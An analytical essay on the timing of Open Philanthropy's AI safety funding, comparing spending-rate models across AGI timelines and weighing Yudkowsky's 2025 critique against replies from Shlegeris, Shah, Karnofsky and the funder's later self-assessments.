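The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, depending on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe. The second column is calculated from the curve the model fits to each timeline. The last two rows of the "hard" column show ranges because the essay gives slightly different figures in different places.

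| Median date | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gain over spending 4% every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 79% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 12–39% |
| 2040 | 41% | 18% | 12% | 6–8% | 6–18% |
| 2050 | 23% | 15% | 10% | 5–9% | 2–12% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, which is too little in all nine cases. But the harm from spending too slowly depends heavily on the timeline. A funder who shared Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 would have gained at most 12%, and possibly only 2%, by switching from a steady 4% a year to the best schedule. With a median of 2030, the gain could have been 39%.

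A funder who expected AI soon could still have focused on the possibility that it would come late, if early success looked hopeless. In the model, this is only occasionally the best choice. It requires a low chance of success now, a steep improvement that funders could reach within a few decades, and little discounting of later success. Influence must also either stay affordable or matter little.

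#### Could the field have used the money?

Spending 5% of $4 billion would have meant $200 million a year, and 35% would have meant $1.4 billion. The field received about $80 million from its largest funder in 2021, and it is far from obvious that it could have used $1.4 billion well. The model includes diminishing returns, but they stay the same over time. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that real funders lacked vetting capacity and large, high-return projects, and added that grantmakers could create more capacity by starting new projects. If returns diminish faster, the best spending rate falls, so a user who believes the field was full will get a lower rate from the model but can't use it to check whether that belief is correct.

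The main model also has no payoff lag. Spending immediately adds to the stock of research, which includes trained researchers as well as results. The model therefore supports spending faster on both two-year experiments and doctorates. Adding a ten-year lag for doctorates would remove much of the benefit of funding them in the 2030 case.

A second model in the same essay is closer to the choice between fast and slow grants. The funder has a stock of capacity, such as people, skills and trust, which grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. The funder can let it grow or use some of it on direct work that soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses at most about 3% of capacity a year on direct work early on. If the median is 2030, it uses 5% to 10%. These results favour patient field-building unless AGI is likely to arrive very soon.

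They also depend on capacity growing very quickly. In every case, the heaviest use of capacity comes after the most likely arrival date for AGI, because waiting adds capacity faster than it adds risk. In the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader found this so counterintuitive that it might be a reason to reject the model. A field that can't find enough leaders may not keep growing by 20% a year, which would weaken the case for waiting.

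Other results support slower spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. Cook later repeated the main calculation with random values for most inputs, and the best constant rate was 4% to 6%. This range comes from few samples, but it is probably a better guide than the 35% figure, which depends on one timeline and one set of guesses.

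The amount of money was also uncertain. Cook and Corlouer based their starting capital on a total of $32.3 billion, more than half of which was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the essay's publication in October 2022. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the chance of success by about 30%, more than most funders could gain by changing their spending schedule.

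Even the estimate of how fast Open Philanthropy was spending depends on share prices. The essay assumes that at least a sixth of Open Philanthropy's money was for AI risk. A sixth of the $17.8 billion it had in 2021 was about $3 billion, so $80 million was just under 3% of that sixth. By October 2022, Forbes put Moskovitz's wealth at $8.2 billion. The same $80 million would have been about 6% of a sixth of that, which is at the top of the range from Cook's later calculation.

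## The dispute over whether long forecasts governed the grants

A shortage of researchers, founders and grantmakers could explain many of Open Philanthropy's slow grants, whatever its staff believed about AI timelines. Yudkowsky thought those beliefs had determined where the money went. On 20 December 2025 he published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, which set out what he had been telling people in private and asked anyone with inside knowledge to correct him. Karnofsky replied, as did two researchers whose organisations Open Philanthropy had funded and several people from Oxford.

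### The charge

According to Yudkowsky, Open Philanthropy and the Oxford part of effective altruism believed that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of it ending in "utter ruin" was 10% or less. He thought they had reached these beliefs through bad reasoning, let them determine the funding, and promoted them publicly at the expense of better ones.

As evidence of the beliefs, he pointed to two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. Cotra's 2020 draft gave a median date for AGI 30 years away, and he recalled that most senior people who disagreed with it expected AGI even later. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of the "multiple stage fallacy", which means splitting an outcome into several steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. The result is very sensitive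 to the guesses. With six steps, raising each probability from 60% to 80% raises the result from about 5% to 26%.

His evidence that these beliefs controlled the funding was mainly his memory of conversations with Open Philanthropy staff. He recalled them telling him in person that the two reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that this sort of view would determine MIRI's chances of getting funded. He did not name the staff or say when the conversations took place. He also acknowledged that he had been an outsider, and that people in effective altruism kept reacting to his account with surprise.

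Yudkowsky asked anyone who wanted to change his mind for evidence from before ChatGPT that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had decided where substantial sums went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate, talks by dissenters or forum posts by mid-level staff, because an organisation can tolerate all of these and still ignore them when it spends money.

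He also refused to count the forecast of at least 10% by 2036 in Open Philanthropy's favour. He compared it to an announcement on a ship that has hit an iceberg. One passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and a few people are starting to listen, when someone in a much more expensive suit announces that expert analysis gives the ship a 10% chance of sinking within the next week. The announcement sounds responsible, and the passengers stay where they are.

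The comparison is more about public opinion than grants, and how well it fits depends on what the audience would otherwise have believed. Karnofsky remembered the forecast as a big bet on early AI compared with what most people implicitly thought, which seems right for the general public in 2016. But the 29 leading researchers in the survey he used gave answers implying a 12% to 28% chance by 2036, so "at least 10%" wouldn't have sounded bold to them. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore more convincing for an audience that already took the subject seriously.

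### Shlegeris on the scenarios that staff had in mind

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research contradicted the charge most directly. His sense was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AI came within 30 years and the risk was above 10%. Many staff thought extra work was more likely to make a difference in those scenarios. Many also believed AI would probably come within 30 years, but Shlegeris's argument didn't depend on this, since a greater chance of making a difference can make up for a scenario's low probability. He thought a policy of doing whatever was best for AI more than 30 years away would have produced very different grants.

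Shlegeris added that Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to encourage people to plan for the possibility of AI in less than 30 years. Yudkowsky answered that this might not excuse Open Philanthropy, depending on what would have happened without it. He thought that only ChatGPT had made people take the danger seriously, and that Open Philanthropy's influence had been clearly harmful from then on. Shlegeris replied that the ship was a poor comparison. He said Open Philanthropy had done much more than make a soothing announcement, since it had been one of the main groups actively preparing for the ship to sink quickly.

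Shlegeris supported his account with only one document, Karnofsky's 2016 remark about AI's priority relative to other causes. He acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims. He also had an interest in the answer, since Redwood had received about $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021. The funder has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

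Even if Shlegeris is right, his claim doesn't show that funders were prepared for AI arriving soon. He was answering a charge about a 30-year median, so he only had to show that staff were thinking about arrival within 30 years. A fellowship that started in 2018 and took ten years to produce results would be ready in 2028, which is plenty of time if AI arrives in 2045. A funder who planned every grant around AI arriving in the 2040s would fit Shlegeris's description and still be badly prepared for AI in 2028.

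### Shah on beliefs, grants and grantees

Rohin Shah, who used to work at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with Yudkowsky about the funder's beliefs. If he had to assign it a single view as of about 2020, he would choose a median forecast of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. He based this partly on non-public information, and added that it left out much variation among the staff.

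But he didn't think these beliefs made much difference to grants for technical research. Like Shlegeris, he thought people almost always want to act on the shorter timelines and higher risks, because those are the cases they can most easily influence. He did not extend this defence to grants for public communication, which he had no special knowledge of. He mostly remembered that few such projects were ready for funding in 2020. Yudkowsky cared a great deal about public communication, so this leaves a substantial part of the charge unanswered.

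Yudkowsky also argued that the funder's beliefs mattered because a grantmaker who says "this is probably decades away, but we'd like some papers just in case" attracts people who agree, and the others learn what the grantmaker wants to hear. He thought the resulting papers could be worse than nothing. Shah remembered Open Philanthropy trying hard to prevent this. When he was at the Berkeley centre, he asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for their opinion, and they declined to give it because they didn't want grantees to fit their work to it. Shah found this frustrating and argued with them. He accepted that some researchers might have conformed anyway.

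Yudkowsky's example was a group of superforecasters who, he said, had given AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He suspected that such groups had sensed which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy would welcome. Another participant found that their published answers implied at least 5%, and pointed to a much clearer disagreement about money:

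| Forecast | Cost of the largest training run |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $100 million in 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $300 million in 2050 |

Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy by agreeing with it would have given much higher numbers. Yudkowsky replied that a funder may prefer critics who make its opinions look daring, but he moved somewhat towards the simpler explanation that the superforecasters were honestly wrong. His reply makes the theory hard to test, since both agreement and disagreement with Open Philanthropy could count as evidence for the theory.

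Shah also denied that Open Philanthropy had set out to promote long timelines. He said it published reports so that other people could examine the arguments. Tom Davidson's later model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave shorter timelines than Cotra's. The report on it came out about two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had worked on the model said that its basic structure existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. That account is evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy waited until short timelines were respectable. Shah thought that a slow and timid organisation could not have noticed the change in opinion, revised its strategy and published a polished report in two months.

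This is good evidence that nobody suppressed the model, but it doesn't fully meet Yudkowsky's test, because for most of 2022 the public could read Cotra's longer forecast but not Davidson's shorter one.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Owen Cotton-Barratt described the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. He agreed that having a large funder publish them confused matters somewhat. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to form beliefs uninfluenced by what pleases one's funders and friends.

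### Karnofsky on predictions and decisions

Karnofsky had overseen the AI work from 2016 to 2022, so he knew more about it than anyone else who replied, but he also had the most reason to defend it. He said the probabilities he published in 2021 also reflected his thinking over the previous several years. Their median was 2060, ten years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's memory that senior dissenters favoured later dates.

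Karnofsky's recorded views on the risk are quite different from what Yudkowsky described. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. In December 2025 he confirmed that he had held this view for most of the period. Karnofsky, who was in charge of the AI grants, therefore considered Carlsmith's 5% too low. Karnofsky's estimate would have affected the size of the AI budget more than the choice between fast and slow grants, since a lower risk reduces the value of both.

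Karnofsky's main defence was that good decisions don't require good predictions. He gave the example of a trader, who can decide well whether to buy a share and how to limit the losses if it falls without working out a probability for every possible future price. He thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and that more precision might not have been worth the effort.

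That is true of the decision to work on AI at all, but less true of how to divide the money, because which grant is better in the earlier invented example changes within that range. Karnofsky addressed this too, saying he had spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and on making sure that it did the most important of those things. Forethought has since argued that detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines, so this seems like a good use of his time. But he didn't say which grants came out of it, so outsiders can't tell how much money the exercise affected.

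Karnofsky also thought that doing what people with short timelines wanted would often have made things worse. He remembered many of them wanting Open Philanthropy to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. He also remembered a common feeling that it should spend as much as possible and fund anything that could plausibly absorb money. He didn't wish he had followed that advice, even assuming AGI was only a year away.

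His point about policy is the stronger of the two. If he had followed the advice in 2019, some of CSET's $55 million would presumably have gone to alignment research, when few people were available to do it and no language models were good enough for many of the later experiments. His point about spending targets is a weaker defence, because a funder can hire more grantmakers, approve small projects faster and make more two-year grants without treating spending as the goal.

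### Comparing the recollections with the grants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from memory. Yudkowsky co-founded an organisation that wanted Open Philanthropy's money, Shlegeris and Shah had worked at organisations that received it, and Karnofsky was defending his own decisions. They may all be honest, but each is describing what people intended five to ten years earlier, after learning how quickly AI improved. Knowing what funders intended also reveals little about how long their grants took to produce results, because a doctoral student takes just as long to finish whether the grantmaker is thinking about 2028 or 2060.

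The grants alone don't clearly show which of the two accounts is right. Take the version of the invented example in which fast work keeps half its value if AI comes late. A funder who ignored the near scenario would score a fast grant at 0.5 and a slow one at 1. A funder who gave the near scenario a 10% probability and five times the leverage would score them at 0.95 and 1.15. Both would choose the slow grant. Yudkowsky's account therefore predicts the ten slow grants out of fifteen, but careful use of the published forecast could also have produced them.

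Grants that would make little sense if advanced AI were far off are more informative. The best example is the $30 million for OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy justified partly by the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon. Dewey described his 20-year criterion in the same year, 2017, long before ChatGPT or this dispute, so his statement and the OpenAI grant are better evidence than anything people remembered in 2025. They come close to meeting Yudkowsky's test, although the people who made those decisions probably still had median forecasts well beyond 2036.

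William MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report, which fits the dates Ord collected in 2017. But neither man was describing the people who approved the grants.

The grants to MIRI fit Yudkowsky's account less well than one might expect. MIRI's theoretical research was better suited to AI arriving later, so a funder guided by long timelines should have been more willing to pay for it than one worried about early AI. Open Philanthropy also had other reasons for caution, including its low opinion of the research. One participant in the 2025 discussion repeated a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. Open Philanthropy itself had said publicly that it worried about appearing to endorse MIRI.

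The dates also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's account. The MIRI grants counted above all came before Cotra's draft, and they grew over time. Staff could have held similar views before anyone wrote them down, as Karnofsky did. But the conversation Yudkowsky remembered must have been about later funding decisions, since it involved both reports.

Yudkowsky seems mostly right about the AI timelines Open Philanthropy's leaders believed in, but mostly wrong that those beliefs alone decided where the money went. The largest fast grant is hard to explain on his account. But that grant was only a quarter of the money counted, and without it the record would contain almost no evidence that Open Philanthropy was preparing for AI in the 2020s.

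### The funder's later judgements

Open Philanthropy has criticised its own grantmaking on different grounds. In its review of 2023, available from Coefficient Giving, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it had hired too slowly for its work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI. Grantmaking in that area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff had only doubled, so each staff member was responsible for about three and a half times as much money. When interest in AI risk surged after ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had too few people to pursue all the new opportunities.

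Money had also become a constraint. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants in this area because its own assets had fallen and FTX had collapsed. It still planned to roughly double its spending there over the next few years, but only if it could find enough grants that met the new standard.

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. He thought it had expanded this funding too slowly and was "playing catchup". The main reasons he gave were that it had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. It had also been slow to notice that better AI was making such research more productive. He thought it had been slow, too, to hire staff for information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models.

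Neither of his main reasons is a long timeline, but they are partly related to timelines, because a funder who expects AI to improve quickly should expect the value of research on it to change quickly too. Berger's regret is hard to reconcile with part of Karnofsky's defence. By 2025 Berger wished that Open Philanthropy had funded technical research more aggressively, which is what Karnofsky remembered people with short timelines asking for. They may both be right, since Karnofsky was defending decisions made up to 2022 and Berger was mostly criticising later ones.

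Berger went further in March 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes him as struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and each year it didn't. This is the clearest admission by a leader of the organisation that he had underestimated the pace of AI progress. However, Berger had spent most of his time there on global health and US policy, so his views are weak evidence of how staff chose AI grants before 2022.

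According to the letter, Open Philanthropy's early grants had "primarily funded talent pipelines and early-stage research centers" and let them try different approaches, because the field was so small and lacked both talented people and a clear strategy. This sounds more like slow field-building than like Shlegeris's account of money aimed at AI arriving early, although one grant can be both. The letter's description also matches the amounts only if CSET counts as a research centre. Centres and fellowships received about 57% of the money in the fifteen grants if CSET is included, but about 10% if it is not.

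Berger's favourite example suggests that training grants could sometimes produce results quickly. He says Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to some Stanford students for a side project, a summer programme for future safety researchers. It became MATS, a mentoring programme whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 scholars each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Some have contributed within a year or two of arriving. The grant cost about a fifth as much as the first class of doctoral fellows. But Berger chose this example because it worked, and most small student projects don't turn into anything similar.

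Open Philanthropy's spending on technical grants rose quickly after it published a detailed request for proposals in early 2025 and simplified its approval process. According to the letter from Coefficient Giving, it made over 200 technical safety grants that year, worth $157 million, compared with $46 million the year before. Across AI safety, security and field-building, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025 and three times the total of the fifteen grants from 2015 to 2020.

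Some of the changes behind this growth could have come much earlier. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. Open Philanthropy could also have set up a team to plan for short timelines before 2025, when Claire Zabel started one. The creation of that team suggests that nobody had kept up such planning full-time, though it doesn't disprove Karnofsky's account of his own planning.

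Other parts of the growth wouldn't have been possible in 2018. There are now far more experienced researchers to fund, and capable models for them to study. Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI work, says that staff time is still the main limit, even though she takes short timelines seriously and has been hiring aggressively. So a shortage of grantmakers doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation is complacent about timelines. Oehlsen also agrees with Karnofsky that giving money away isn't the goal, and expects to keep rejecting many good proposals.

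### What the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 change

Karnofsky wrote in December 2025 that he now put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, and would say the same for about 2031. Forecasts have shortened further since then. In the AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

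These are forecasts of different events. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the 2025 discussion that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Barnett's median for that was still around 2045, and he didn't think events had proved Cotra wrong. Replacing the best AI researchers is a narrower milestone that could come years before growth on that scale. But it may be the more important deadline for a research grant, because a newly trained safety researcher will have much less to add once AI can do the same work.

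The estimated payoff lags show what an early arrival would mean for the grants of 2015 to 2020:

| Recipients | Amount | Main influence begins | If the deadline is 2027 | If the deadline is 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Montreal, Future of Humanity Institute, Future of Life Institute | $35.6 million | 2022 or earlier | at least 5 years early | at least 9 years early |
| CSET | $55.0 million | about 2026 | 1 year early | 5 years early |
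| Berkeley centre, including the grant for its outside help | $6.5 million | 2028–2029 | 1–2 years late | 2–3 years early |
| Doctoral fellowships | $5.9 million | 2028–2030 | 1–3 years late | 1–3 years early |
| MIRI | $14.6 million | 2026–2030 at the earliest | between 1 year early and 3 years late, at best | 1–5 years early, at best |

With a deadline of 2031, every grant could be in time, though some only just. If the deadline were 2027, about a fifth of the money would have its main influence too late, rising to about two-thirds if CSET also took two years longer than estimated. The lag estimates are rough. Many of the people involved have already done useful work, so "late" here means that most of the expected benefit would come after the deadline.

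The disadvantage of slow grants also depends on when the funder made them. A grant with a ten-year lag had to start by 2017 to produce results by 2027, or by 2021 to produce results by 2031. Karnofsky's case for starting slow work immediately therefore looks better now than it did in 2016, while the case for continuing to make such grants in the early 2020s looks worse.

None of this proves that Open Philanthropy should have known. If AI does arrive by 2036, the result will favour a forecaster who gave that a 40% chance in 2016 over one who gave it 10%, by four to one. That is a good reason to trust the first forecaster more in future, but it doesn't show that the second misread the evidence, because things with a 10% probability do sometimes happen.

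Some of the people with short timelines were also wrong. In 2017 a couple of leading researchers argued that AGI would arrive within about five years. A funder who fully believed them would have tried to spend nearly everything by 2022 and had little left when capable language models made safety research more productive.

Yudkowsky gave funders few numbers. One participant in the 2025 discussion used a bet and a tweet, neither entirely serious, to infer that Yudkowsky's median was 2028 to 2030. Yudkowsky replied that his main message to Cotra had been that neither of them knew the date, and that her estimate was too late if he had to choose a direction. Funders could still have used that message, because someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive has no good reason to put 90% of the probability after 2036.

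Karnofsky accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. He could think of very few people who had publicly given specific probabilities that now looked better than his, and named Kokotajlo as one.
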